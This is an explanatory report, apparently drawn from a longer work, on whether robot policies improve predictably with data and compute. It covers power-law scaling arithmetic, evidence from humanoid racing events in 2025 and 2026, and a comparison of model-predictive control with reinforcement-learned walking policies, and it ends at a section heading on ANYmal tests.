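# Do robots improve predictably with more data and compute?

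## What it would mean for robots to improve predictably with scale

In robot learning, engineers train a robot's controlling program, called a policy, on data instead of writing out its behaviour rule by rule. The policy is usually a neural network. Many times a second, it takes in camera images, joint angles and perhaps a written instruction, and outputs the next joint positions or motor torques. Since 2020, developers of language models have worked with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that give a model's error as a function of data, model size or compute (the amount of calculation used in training). These formulas let a company estimate what a training run will achieve before paying for it. Roboticists would like to do the same, and at least one company says it already can.

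Policies do two different jobs, locomotion and manipulation. Locomotion means moving the body from place to place, and whole-body control extends it to anything that needs balance and many joints at once, such as getting up after a fall. Manipulation means handling objects, such as grasping a cup, folding a shirt or inserting a plug. The two jobs draw on different data, so a scaling law for walking implies little about folding. A walking robot deals mostly with its own body and the ground, which engineers can simulate easily, so a computer can generate years of practice. A robot that folds shirts deals with cloth, which is harder to simulate, so developers of manipulation policies rely much more on recordings of people.

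Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded demonstrations. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A person steers a robot through a task by remote control (teleoperation) while a computer records the robot's state, camera images and movements. In training, the network receives the state and images from one moment and predicts the next action, for example a set of joint angles. The training software then adjusts the network to reduce the difference between the predicted and recorded actions. The prediction error is the average difference on recordings kept out of training, so it can be measured without running a robot.

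Reinforcement learning needs no recordings. The policy tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good outcomes such as staying upright, and shifts towards the actions that raised the reward. For robots this happens mostly in simulation, where falls cause no damage. Developers can also combine reinforcement learning with learning from demonstrations. *Learning Modular Robot Locomotion from Demonstrations* (2022) added the two objectives together for robots with legs and wheels, and the demonstrations shortened training even when they came from robots of a different design.

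Developers usually train large policies in two stages. Pretraining uses a big, varied dataset, and post-training then adapts the model to a particular robot, set of instructions or task. Many developers start with a model already pretrained on images and text and teach it to output robot actions, which makes it a vision-language-action model. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, a November 2025 announcement from the robotics company Generalist AI, gives a commercial example. The company pretrained on 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation and, in one experiment, post-trained on only 5.6 hours of task-specific recordings.

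### The power law and its arithmetic

Most scaling laws are power laws. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted the following formula to text, and Generalist AI later fitted it to robot actions:

L(D) = (D_c/D)^α

L is the error, D is the amount of data, and the constant D_c is the amount of data at which the error would equal 1. The exponent α sets how fast the error falls as data increases. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) points out that the formula gives a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. Every tenfold increase in data therefore multiplies the error by the same factor.

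Multiplying D by a factor k multiplies the error by k^(−α), so halving the error requires k = 2^(1/α). Because α is in the denominator of the exponent, modest differences in α make enormous differences in k.

| Exponent α | Doubling the data cuts error by | Data needed to halve error | Data needed to cut error tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.3 | 19% | about 10 times | about 2,150 times |
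| 0.1 | 7% | about 1,000 times | 10 billion times |

A laboratory with 1,000 hours of recordings would need about 10,000 hours to halve its error at α = 0.3. At α = 0.1 it would need about a million hours, which is more than a century of one robot running continuously. Error would fall just as predictably in both cases, but only the first amount of data is practical to collect. For text, Kaplan and colleagues measured a data exponent of about 0.095. For robots, Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph on machines that sense and act in the physical world, concludes that the evidence does not yet establish a universal exponent.

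The formula above lets error fall towards zero for ever. Real error seldom does, so researchers often add an error floor:

L(D) = L_∞ + A·D^(−α)

L_∞ is the error that remains no matter how much data there is, and A sets the size of the part that more data can remove. In text, some error remains because nobody can always guess the next word. In robot recordings, some remains because two competent people may pick up the same cup in different ways, and because camera images don't show how heavy a closed box is.

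More data reduces only the part of the error above the floor, so no amount of data can bring the error below it. Suppose the error is 0.30 and the floor is 0.10. Halving the error to 0.15 means cutting the excess from 0.20 to 0.05, a factor of four. At α = 0.3, that takes about 100 times as much data, compared with about 10 times if there were no floor.

Leaving a floor out of the fit also distorts the exponent. On logarithmic axes, the steepness of the curve at any point equals α times the share of the error that lies above the floor. If the error is 0.20 and the floor is 0.10, fitting the simple formula to nearby points gives half the true exponent. Generalist AI's formula has no floor, so a long-range forecast from it relies on any floor being well below the predicted errors.

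Even with a floor, one exponent fits only part of the curve. In *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, Zhao and Ren (2026) describe a plateau at small datasets, where the model does no better than a best guess, followed by the straight stretch and then a flattening towards the floor. A few points from the straight stretch are little help in predicting where it ends.

### What scaling laws did for language models

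Scaling laws let developers calculate how large a language model to train instead of guessing. Kaplan and colleagues found some trends that held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and developers used them to decide how to divide compute between a larger model and more text. The 2020 fit got this division wrong, recommending a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times the text for ten times the compute. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models, fitted a law with a floor and separate terms for model size and data, and concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, to train a model a quarter of its size on more than four times the text. The smaller model did better across a large range of tasks.

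The clearest success at forecasting is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI accurately forecast the model's final error by fitting a power law with a floor to training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve a subset of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. This second forecast is closer to what a roboticist needs because it concerns finished tasks. It went well for most groups of problems, but GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group, and OpenAI reported that certain other abilities remained hard to predict.

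Other studies have found performance harder to predict. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that performance on tasks closely followed a linear scaling trend in only 39% of cases. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested forecasts from the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, and found that they grew worse as the gap in compute widened between the models used to fit the formula and the models being predicted.

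Part of the difficulty is that fitting a scaling law well takes many training runs. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) varied the training settings of small language models. They could not estimate a law reliably from 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, but they obtained an accurate one with 256. Their smallest models train in under an hour on one graphics processor. To fit a law for success rates as carefully, a robotics laboratory would also have to test its policies on physical robots, and few could do that hundreds of times.

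Language models offer a partial precedent for predictable improvement. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) argues that scaling laws make progress predictable despite diminishing returns. That seems right for prediction error, but the record on particular tasks is mixed.

### Four claims in one word

People who call robot progress "predictable" may be making any of four claims:

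1. A curve fits the points that researchers have measured.
2. The curve forecasts points that researchers held back, or runs larger than any in the fit.
3. The curve forecasts the success rate on real robots, meaning the share of attempts in which a robot completes the task.
4. Robots' abilities rise steadily by the calendar.

A formula with two or three adjustable constants will closely fit half a dozen steadily falling points whether or not it predicts later ones. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) showed that the constants that best fit a measured curve are generally not the ones that extrapolate best, and recommended judging a scaling law by the accuracy of its forecasts.

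The forecast also depends on the choice of formula. *RoboJEPA* (2026) studied a robot world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change when the robot acts. It compared four candidate formulas and adopted a second-order power law, in which the exponent changes as compute grows. A plain power law can give nearly the same values over the measured range but diverge beyond it. Zhao and Ren show that even when the formula is right, uncertainty about the exponent widens the forecast's range with every further multiple of the resource.

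We can forecast a robot's prediction error accurately and still not know how often it will succeed. In an invented example, a company trains a robot arm to lift mugs onto a shelf. The prediction error is 0.40 after 1,000 demonstrations, 0.20 after 10,000, and 0.10 after 100,000. These points lie on a power law with α = 0.3, and the company correctly forecasts an error of 0.05 for a million demonstrations. But after each of these training runs, the arm gets the mug onto the shelf in six attempts out of ten.

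Averaging the error over all time steps hides the problem. Each recording has 500 steps, and in 495 of them the arm moves through empty air, where more data bring it ever closer to the path a person would take. The outcome depends on the other five, when the fingers close and the gripper blocks the camera's view of the handle. Error in those steps stays at 0.40 however many recordings the company buys, because the arm needs a second camera to see the handle. But those five steps add only 0.004 to the average, too little to notice on the plot.

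Researchers have seen a milder version of this in practice. Shanghai AI Laboratory cites robomimic, a study of learning from demonstrations, in which the saved version of a policy with the lowest error on held-back recordings succeeded significantly less often than the best version.

Steady improvement on each step of a task can also look like a breakthrough to someone who tracks only completed tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a robot fails each one independently 20% of the time. It completes about 1% of its attempts. Halving the failure rate per step to 10%, then to 5% and 2.5%, raises the completion rate to about 12%, 36% and 60%. The completion rate may well be predictable in such a case, but only by someone who knows how the steps combine.

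The calendar claim also depends on how fast data and compute grow. Potter reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training sets for language models have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Halving error takes 1/α doublings, so at that pace it would take 20 months at α = 0.3 and five years at α = 0.1. If robot data grow more slowly, halving error will take longer under the same scaling law. Robots can also improve every year without any scaling law, through better motors or algorithms. *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, from Understanding Robots, says its writer does not know how quickly robots' abilities are advancing and doubts that anyone else does.

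### The premises of the strong claim

The strong claim is about general-purpose robots: robots that can do many different tasks in places they were not trained in, without new engineering for each. It holds that developers can forecast how such robots will improve from the data and compute they put in. Generalist AI comes close to it in describing models "whose capabilities predictably scale with physical interaction data". To get there one needs roughly these premises:

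1. Robots' performance has risen, on measures that allow a fair comparison over time.
2. Learning caused the rise. The alternatives include better hardware and classical methods such as model-predictive control, which repeatedly solves a short planning problem using equations of the robot's motion.
3. Error falls along a curve regular enough to forecast, in whole-body control and in manipulation.
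4. Lower error brings more success on real robots.
5. Somebody can supply the data and compute that the curve calls for.
6. The demonstrations and benchmarks that people cite as evidence measure general ability.

Some of these claims matter more than others. If classical engineering explained most past progress, learning might still drive progress over the next decade, though the past would be poor evidence for it. But if lower error did not lead to more success, even a perfectly predictable error curve would be of little use to anyone buying a robot.

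The idea that robots improve along a regular curve already has some support. *Neural Scaling Laws for Embodied AI* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) pooled published robot studies to look for such a curve, and *Teach and Grow* (2026) summarises the result as power-law-like improvement with data, model size and compute. But the studies do not all measure scale in the same way. Some count demonstrations, others count environments or robot bodies, and others measure the computation a robot uses while acting. *Teach and Grow* adds that these laws do not directly describe a robot that keeps acquiring reusable skills after deployment, as many people imagine a general-purpose robot would.

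Data supply is a problem for robots that language models largely avoided. Shanghai AI Laboratory notes that the usual calculation assumes every unit of data is equally informative and compute is the only cost. Robot recordings are highly correlated with one another, which makes much of a large dataset effectively repetitive. Collecting recordings also takes robots, operators and time to reset the scene, which a compute budget doesn't include.

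Robots can improve predictably with scale and still not be good enough to use. When Generalist AI introduced GEN-0's successor, it said GEN-0 had shown that scaling laws exist in robotics but did not perform well enough for commercial settings. Those settings require a high level of performance. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* observes that it is much easier to build a machine that does a task once than one that does it hundreds of times a day for years.

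## How humanoid and legged robots have improved over time

In 2025 the best humanoid robots ran a half-marathon at a slow jog. The fastest now outrun any person. Running has the clearest public record of any robot ability because it is measured the same way every year, so it is the easiest place to check the first premise of the strong claim, that performance has risen. It is harder to say what caused the rise, or whether robots' hands have improved as much as their legs.

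### From the DARPA finals to the first running records

In June 2015 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the finals of its Robotics Challenge, a contest organised after the Fukushima nuclear accident to advance robots for disaster work. Teams had an hour for eight tasks, which KAIST, the Korean university whose team won, lists as driving a vehicle, getting out of it, opening a door, turning a valve, drilling a hole in a wall, crossing rubble, climbing stairs and a surprise task such as pushing a button. The winning robot, DRC-HUBO, finished in 44 minutes and 28 seconds and beat 22 others, according to Science News' *Humanoid robot tops other bots in defense agency's challenge*. Scientific American reported that the next two took just over 50 and 55 minutes. Robohub counted ten teams that scored more than half the available points.

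The robots also had a lot of human help. IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Robotics Challenge* describes operators in garages hundreds of metres away interpreting the sensor data and telling the robots what to do. Even so, the robots fell often. *7 Things We Learned After the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Crowe, 2015) mentions the falls among the reasons people found the event underwhelming. DRC-HUBO had wheels on its knees, so it could kneel and roll where other robots had to walk. Its team leader, Jun Ho Oh, told IEEE Spectrum that two-legged walking was "not very stable yet".

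Six years later a two-legged robot called Cassie, which Alan Fern and Jonathan Hurst of Oregon State University helped build, ran five kilometres outdoors. Hurst believes Cassie was the first two-legged robot to control its own running outdoors using reinforcement learning, according to Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026). In 2022 Cassie set a Guinness record by running 100 metres in 24.73 seconds, an average of 4.0 metres per second, which is slower than a fit amateur.

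### The Beijing half-marathons

E-Town, a development zone in Beijing, held the first half-marathon for humanoid robots in April 2025. Tiangong Ultra, from the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics (X-Humanoid), won in 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. In April 2026 the winner was Lightning, from the Chinese phone maker Honor, in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. The winning robot's average speed had risen from 2.2 to 7.0 metres per second in a year. The human world record at the time was 57 minutes and 20 seconds, an average of 6.1 metres per second.

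The share of teams that finished rose less, from about 30% to a little under half. Six of 20 teams completed the 2025 race, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot surpasses human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026), though Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026) counts 21 starters. In 2026, 47 teams finished, a completion rate of over 45% according to *Humanoid robots breaks human marathon record! How much progress has been made?* (Chenxi, 2026). The comparison is rough because only the 2025 winner met that year's limit of 3 hours and 10 minutes, and the organisers allowed half an hour more in 2026.

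Sources disagree on how many teams took part in 2026. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Humans and Robots to Run Same Course* (2026) reported applications from over 100 teams with more than 300 robots. Newsgd's *China's humanoid robot half marathon showcases nationwide industry momentum* (2026) also gives more than 300 robots but only "over 70 teams". If Newsgd's team count is right, the 47 finishers were at most two thirds of the field.

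Estimates of the share that ran autonomously also differ. Scientific American gives 38%, the same figure the city had published for registrations a month before the race. The Associated Press, in *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026), reported about 40%, and The Express Tribune (2026) nearly half. People controlled the rest remotely. "Autonomous" had a narrow meaning here, because the robots followed a course their teams had mapped and rehearsed, with support crews behind them. Li (2026) reports that the rules also let autonomous teams intervene by hand in four kinds of situations.

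Another Honor robot, steered by remote control, crossed the line first in 48 minutes and 19 seconds. To encourage autonomy, officials multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2, which raised its time to about 57:59 and gave the title to the self-navigating Lightning. The two robots' raw times differ by only 4%, so Honor seems to have lost little speed by doing without a pilot on a mapped course.

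Both of these robots fell near the end. Lightning hit a barricade in the final stretch, and people had to help it up before it could finish. The remote-controlled robot fell 100 metres from the line, according to Ara (2026). It isn't clear how difficult the terrain was. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026) lists more than ten types of terrain, including slopes and narrow sections, but Chenxi describes the courses in both years as flat roads.

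### The World Humanoid Robot Games

Beijing also hosts the World Humanoid Robot Games, first held in August 2025 and again in August 2026. The table lists the winning times from the Games and the half-marathons, with average speeds in metres per second.

| Distance | Best robot in 2025 | Best robot in 2026 | Human record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 21.50 s (4.7) | 8.64 s (11.6) | 9.58 s (10.4) |
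| 400 m | 88.03 s (4.5) | 38.15 s (10.5) | 43.03 s (9.3) |
| 1,500 m | 6:34.40 (3.8) | 2:21.64 (10.6) | 3:26 (7.3) |
| Half-marathon | 2:40:42 (2.2) | 50:26 (7.0) | 57:20 (6.1) |

The 100-metre record fell during the 2026 Games from 9.39 seconds on the opening day to 8.86 in a semi-final and 8.64 in the final. The same model, Tiangong Ultra, set all three times, according to the Associated Press in *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026). X-Humanoid itself reported the 400-metre time in the table. Earlier in the Games, CP24's *Robots can outrun humans, but can they plug in a cable?* (2026) reported 39.7 seconds for the same distance.

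The Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Underway in Beijing* (2026) reports that robots' best standing high jump rose from 0.96 to 2.88 metres, and their best long jump from 1.25 to over 7 metres. News reports compared the high jump with the human record of 2.45 metres, but that record was set with a run-up.

The human record speed over 1,500 metres is 30% lower than over 100 metres, while the robots' speed dropped by less than 10%. Motors don't tire as muscles do, as long as they stay cool and the battery lasts, which probably explains why the robots' largest margin over people came at 1,500 metres.

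The 2025 winning time for 100 metres, 21.50 seconds, may not be the time the robot actually took. Oitzman (2025), in *Inaugural World Humanoid Robot Games step into the spotlight*, reports that the winner crossed the line third but took the title because officials multiplied the times of autonomous robots by 0.8. If 21.50 seconds is the adjusted time, the robot actually took about 26.9 seconds, and the winning speed tripled over the next year instead of rising to two and a half times its 2025 level.

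The organisers also made the rules on autonomy stricter. In 2025 people steered the robots that won the 400 and 1,500 metres. In 2026 all the sports events except "the 100-meter and 400-meter hurdles" required full autonomy, according to Botswana Daily News' *Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test* (2026). That wording leaves it unclear whether the flat 100 metres was exempt. At 400 and 1,500 metres, autonomous robots therefore beat the times set by human-steered robots a year earlier, which makes the gain more impressive.

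The robots still had trouble stopping. In the 100-metre final, several of them, including the champion, crashed into a padded barrier past the finish line. Some gave off sparks, staff used fire extinguishers on them, and almost all the runners left on stretchers. Other robots at the Games tripped, broke apart or caught fire. Human sprinters can slow down and walk away after a race. Engineers who don't need their robot to stop can trade safety and durability for speed, so the sprint record probably overstates how fast a robot could usefully run.

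### Why two annual results cannot establish a curve

Performance has clearly risen, but that says little about whether the rise is regular. Any two points fit a straight line exactly, and they fit a power law, an exponential or a levelling-off curve just as well. These curves give wildly different forecasts for the 100 metres in 2027:

- If the speed rises by the same amount as last year, the winner will take 5.4 seconds.
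- If the speed is multiplied by the same factor, the winner will take 3.5 seconds and average more than 100 kilometres an hour.
- If the time falls by the same number of seconds, the winner will finish about four seconds before the start.
- If the speed levels off, the winner may take eight seconds or a little more.

With Cassie's record included, the best speed in these results rose by only 15% between 2022 and 2025. Extending that trend by a year would have predicted about 20.5 seconds for 2026, more than twice the actual time. Cassie had legs and no upper body, so the comparison is imperfect, but the three results show no sign of steady growth.

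Winning times also depend on how many teams enter. The Games grew from 280 teams to 666 and the half-marathon from about 20 to perhaps 100. The best of 100 attempts will usually beat the best of 20 even if the typical robot is no better. A median time over the same course would be a better measure of the field if it counted the robots that didn't finish. Chance also affects winning times. Tiangong Ultra's best time fell by 8% within five days at the 2026 Games, so the year's best time depends somewhat on how many races the organisers schedule.

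More race results will help with some of this. The third half-marathon will take place on 18 April 2027, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *2027 Beijing E-Town Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Opens Global Registration* (2026). But even ten annual results would only test whether robots improve steadily from year to year. To fit a scaling law, researchers would need to know how much simulated practice and compute went into each robot's policy, which race results don't include.

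People close to the field can still forecast well without a formula. Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, predicted early in 2026 that a humanoid could run 100 metres in under ten seconds by the middle of the year, according to Global Times' *Unitree's H1 robot hits 10 m/s sprint speed* (2026). Robots did it in August. Wang knew privately how his own company's machines were performing, which probably helped him more than any trend in public results.

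### What made the robots faster

Honor's engineers mostly credit the robot's body. Du Xiaodi, a test development engineer at the company, told the Associated Press that the design copied elite human runners, with legs about 95 centimetres long, and used a powerful liquid-cooling system. Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American that motors could already run fast over short distances, but heat limited them over long ones. Chenxi reports that teams cut joint temperatures from 70–80°C to about 60°C.

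Ding also points to Lightning's weight distribution, with huge motors at the hips and knees but small arms and very light shins and feet. A runner loses energy every time a foot hits the ground, and lighter lower legs reduce that loss. Honor left off the hands, which is sensible for a runner. But a robot without hands can't do household work, so some of the gain in speed came from giving up other abilities.

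Longer battery life and faster battery changes also helped. Lightning's battery lasted more than 10 kilometres, compared with 4 or 5 for earlier robots, so it needed only one change. Teams cut the time per change from three or four minutes to ten seconds. The 2025 winner changed batteries three times, which at four minutes each would have taken 12 minutes. The winning time fell by 110 minutes, so battery changes account for about a tenth of the improvement. Most of the rest must have come from running faster and losing less time to falls and overheating.

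Popa (2026), in *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record*, reports that Honor lengthened its robot's legs by another 10 centimetres for the Games, to 1.05 metres. If the robot takes steps of the same shape at the same rate, its speed rises in proportion to leg length, in this case by about 10%. But no plausible change in leg length could explain a doubling or tripling of speed.

Learning contributed to these improvements, but perhaps only a little to the past year's gains. Fern told Scientific American that training in physics simulations, the technique that made Cassie run, probably underlies robots like Lightning too. He attributes the change between the two half-marathons to "good old-fashioned engineering and investment". Hurst says that teams around the world now reproduce Cassie's approach at a fraction of the cost. On this account, learning made fast running possible, but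 better hardware and more money explain most of the recent sharp drop in winning times, since the technique was already several years old.

Chenxi disagrees with Fern and calls the evolution of the robot's "brain" the core breakthrough of the 2026 race, but Fern's explanation fits the results better. Chenxi's evidence is that more teams used autonomous navigation. Navigation determines where a robot runs and has little to do with how fast it can run, and a person steered the fastest robot in the race.

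Still, it's hard to divide the credit exactly between hardware and learning, because each depends on the other. A stronger motor helps little until a policy can use it without making the robot fall, and a team that changes a robot's legs will usually have to retrain its policy. Compute can also help in ways other than training a policy. Honor used simulation to work through nearly 30,000 design schemes in three months, according to Chenxi. A scaling law for policies wouldn't capture that benefit.

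Comparing robots with the same name does not reliably separate better control from changes to the body, because makers revise their robots without renaming them. Xinhua's photographs of the 2026 half-marathon, for example, show entries labelled both "Tiangong Ultra-2025" and "Tiangong Ultra-2026". Unitree's H1 averaged 4.5 metres per second when it won the 400 metres in August 2025, and the following April a company video showed an H1 reaching 10.1, with a warning that the measuring device might be inaccurate. Better control would explain most of the increase if the body had not changed, but part of the gap comes from comparing a peak speed with an average.

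Measuring how much data and compute contributed would require testing old and new policies on the same robot body, then training one policy with different amounts of simulated practice. Without such results, nobody can say what percentage of the improvement came from data and compute. Fern and Ding's testimony suggests that they accounted for the smaller part of the gain between 2025 and 2026, and the races provide no good evidence that more training data would have produced the same improvement.

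### Household and industrial events at the same Games

The 2026 Games also had 21 events based on work in places such as factories, hotels, homes and restaurants. In the hotel contest, robots had 30 minutes to move luggage, restock a guest room and make beds. In the restaurant contest, they had to set a microwave timer to five minutes, and lost points if the setting was off by more than a minute. Other contests involved weighing powder, picking up beans with tweezers and connecting flexible cables.

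The Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* (2026) reports that many robots arranged nameplates, printed documents and shredded paper without human control. In another contest, robots had 30 minutes to charge three vehicles and put the connectors back. The report gives race times to the hundredth of a second but no success rates for the office or charging tasks, so "many robots" could mean most of the entrants or a handful.

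The organisers seem to have expected people to help in the work events, because a remote-controlled robot could still earn half the points, whereas most of the sports required full autonomy. Most of the work events were also new in 2026, so they have no earlier results for comparison. The Games therefore offer strong evidence of progress in running but almost none about whether manipulation has improved.

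Robots in the 2015 DARPA finals opened doors, turned valves and used drills, but operators made many of the decisions, so the results can't be compared directly with those of newer robots. A robot that picks beans in 2026 may be far ahead of DRC-HUBO, or it may have practised that one task for months. To find out, someone would have to run newer robots through the 2015 course and record how much help each one received.

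A running track is also much easier for a robot than a kitchen. Its surface barely changes, and the robot repeats nearly the same movement at every step. Roberts, a professor of robotics at Queensland University of Technology, gives the contrasting example of loading a dishwasher. The robot must find each object, sometimes in lighting that is difficult for robots but not for people, choose how hard to grip it, and adjust if a plate slips. Roberts argues that the hardest part is noticing that something has gone wrong and working out what to do next. Robots in the 100 metres rarely needed to do that, since a fall usually ended the race.

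Wang similarly said, in a Xinhua report that Botswana Daily News carried, that robots with enough training data can succeed nearly every time in controlled settings, but that performance can fall sharply when the object or the surroundings change. He expects a breakthrough when a robot can enter an unfamiliar place and complete about 80% of everyday tasks from simple instructions. His prediction for the ten-second sprint was off by only a couple of months, but he says this breakthrough could take anywhere from two or three years to ten.

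## Learned controllers and classical engineering compared

A robot's race result can improve because of better control or a better body. To isolate the effect of control, engineers can run a classical controller and a learned policy on the same robot, as several groups have done since 2019. Learned policies usually do better on rough ground and in acrobatic movements. The gap is small for ordinary walking, and classical methods remain ahead in some work, notably repetitive factory jobs.

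### How a classical controller makes a robot walk

A classical controller calculates each movement from equations of physics as the robot moves. *Highly Dynamic Quadruped Locomotion via Whole-Body Impulse Control and Model Predictive Control* (Kim, Di Carlo and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical one for Mini-Cheetah, a small four-legged robot from MIT.

The controller starts from a simplified model that treats the robot as a single solid lump, with the ground pushing on it through the feet. The sum of those pushes, minus the robot's weight, determines how the lump accelerates, and where they act determines how it turns.

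Next, the controller plans which feet will touch the ground, when and where. A scheduler defines a gait by setting only when in the cycle each foot lands and how long it stays down. A footstep planner then puts each foot roughly below its shoulder, adjusting for speed and turning.

Model-predictive control (MPC) then works out how hard each foot should push, by solving this problem:

minimise Σ ( ‖x(k+1) − x_ref(k+1)‖²_Q + ‖f(k)‖²_R ), summed over the coming time steps k

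subject to x(k+1) = A_k·x(k) + B_k·f(k) + g

and |f_x| ≤ μ·f_z, |f_y| ≤ μ·f_z, f_z > 0

Here x(k) is the body's position, tilt and velocities at step k, x_ref is the motion the operator wants, and f(k) is the set of forces at the feet. The first term penalises deviations from the desired motion, and the weights in Q set which deviations matter most. The second term penalises large forces, with weights R. The equation on the next line is the simplified physics, where A_k projects the current motion to the next step, B_k converts foot forces into changes of motion, and g adds gravity.

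The last line keeps the feet from slipping. The upward force f_z must be positive, because a foot can push on the ground but not pull on it. The sideways forces f_x and f_y can't exceed the upward force times μ, the friction coefficient. If a foot presses down with 100 newtons, a controller that assumes μ = 0.5 can plan a forward push of up to 50 newtons. On a wet floor where μ is 0.2, the ground can supply only 20 newtons, so a 50-newton push makes the foot slip.

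The computer plans a whole gait cycle ahead but applies only the first set of forces. It then measures the robot's state and plans again (*Adaptive MPC-based quadrupedal robot control under periodic disturbances*, 2025). Mini-Cheetah does this 30 to 40 times a second, which lets it correct for pushes and stumbles.

Finally, a whole-body controller turns the plan into motor torques, using a more detailed model that includes every joint. *Whole Body Model Predictive Control for Spin-Aware Quadrupedal Table Tennis* (2025) gives a compact version:

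minimise ‖q̈ − q̈_des‖²

subject to M(q)·q̈ + C(q, q̇) = τ_g + B·u + Jᵀ(q)·λ, with the foot forces λ inside the friction limits

The vector q holds the positions of the body and all the joints, q̈ is their acceleration, and q̈_des is the planned acceleration. The constraint is Newton's second law for the whole machine. M describes how mass is distributed, C accounts for forces that arise from the motion, and τ_g is gravity. B·u is the effect of the motor torques u, and Jᵀ·λ is the effect of the ground's push on the joints. The solver picks the torques that bring q̈ as close as possible to q̈_des. Mini-Cheetah's version also keeps the foot forces close to those from MPC, and runs 500 times a second.

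With this controller, Mini-Cheetah used six gaits and reached 3.7 metres per second. Humanoids used similar methods. Almost all the robots at the 2015 DARPA finals solved a whole-body optimisation problem at every time step, according to *Straight-Leg Walking Through Underconstrained Whole-Body Control* (2017).

### How a robot learns to walk in simulation

Reinforcement learning replaces the planned footsteps with practice, and adjusts the policy to make the expected total reward as large as possible:

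maximise E[ Σ γ^t·r_t ]

The reward at time t is r_t, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E means the average over many attempts.

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues trained a policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a medium dog, by simulating thousands of copies at once on a single graphics processor (*Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). Their reward had nine terms. The main ones rewarded moving at the commanded speed, and others penalised collisions and jerky joint movements. Each simulated robot began on easy ground. It moved up a level when it walked off the edge of its terrain and dropped back if it covered less than half the distance it should have. The height of the stair steps increased from 5 to 20 centimetres.

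Training took less than four minutes for flat ground and 20 minutes for uneven ground. Earlier policies that also sensed the terrain took 82 to 120 hours.

The simulator has to resemble the real robot closely enough for a policy trained in it to work on the robot. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, found that the motors were the main difficulty. They trained one policy with idealised motors and another with a motor model that they had tuned by hand for more than a week. The real ANYmal robot fell before completing a step with either policy. They then trained a small neural network on less than four minutes of recordings from the robot to predict the motors' real torques. The real robot walked when it used a policy trained in simulation with this network.

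Engineers also randomise the simulated physics so that the policy can't depend on any one set of values. Hwangbo and colleagues varied the masses of the robot's parts by up to 15%. Rudin and colleagues varied the friction of the ground, added noise to the sensor readings, and pushed the robots every ten seconds. A policy that stays upright across the whole range of conditions will probably cope with a real robot whose physics are within that range. *Adaptive Legged Locomotion via Online Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2025) points out that the drawback is a more conservative policy. For example, a robot trained to handle ice may walk more cautiously than it needs to on carpet.

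After training, the engineers copy the network onto the robot. There, a simple feedback loop, a form of classical control, turns the network's target joint positions into torques.

### Why extra training compute helps only the learned policy directly

A classical controller does most of its computing while the robot walks, and a learned policy does most of it beforehand. Mini-Cheetah's computer produces 40 solutions a second, so it has 25 milliseconds for each one. The policies of Hwangbo and colleagues took up to 11 hours to train on a personal computer, but needed 25 microseconds to choose an action, using about 0.1% of the robot's onboard computing power.

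More training compute lets a policy practise on more terrain and recover from more falls, and the network's weights store what it learns. Model predictive control (MPC) has no comparable way to store the results of advance computation, so even after a month of supercomputer time, the solver would still have only 25 milliseconds to solve the same problem. A faster computer on the robot would help, because the solver could plan further ahead or use a more detailed model, but the battery limits how powerful that computer can be.

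Classical engineers can also use computation in advance, to tune a controller's weights automatically or to plan a difficult jump for MPC to follow. *ZEST* (Sleiman, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the second method as the basis of the parkour and dance routines of Atlas, a humanoid made by the US company Boston Dynamics. But a stored jump is mostly useful for that jump, whereas practice on thousands of terrains can help a robot on terrain it has never encountered.

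In two studies, learned controllers performed better with more training compute. Rudin and colleagues got their best policy from the largest batches of simulated experience, but training took longer. Sleiman and colleagues trained a simulated Atlas to reproduce human movements, using a virtual force that supported the robot early in training and gradually faded. Without this force, the policy needed about 20 hours to reach the success rate that the full method reached in ten, so the better training method helped as much as doubling the compute.

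More training doesn't help indefinitely. Hwangbo and colleagues stopped each training session when the policy's average performance no longer rose by at least a set amount. After that point, a better simulator or reward may improve the policy more than further training.

### Tests on ANYmal, 2019 to 2022

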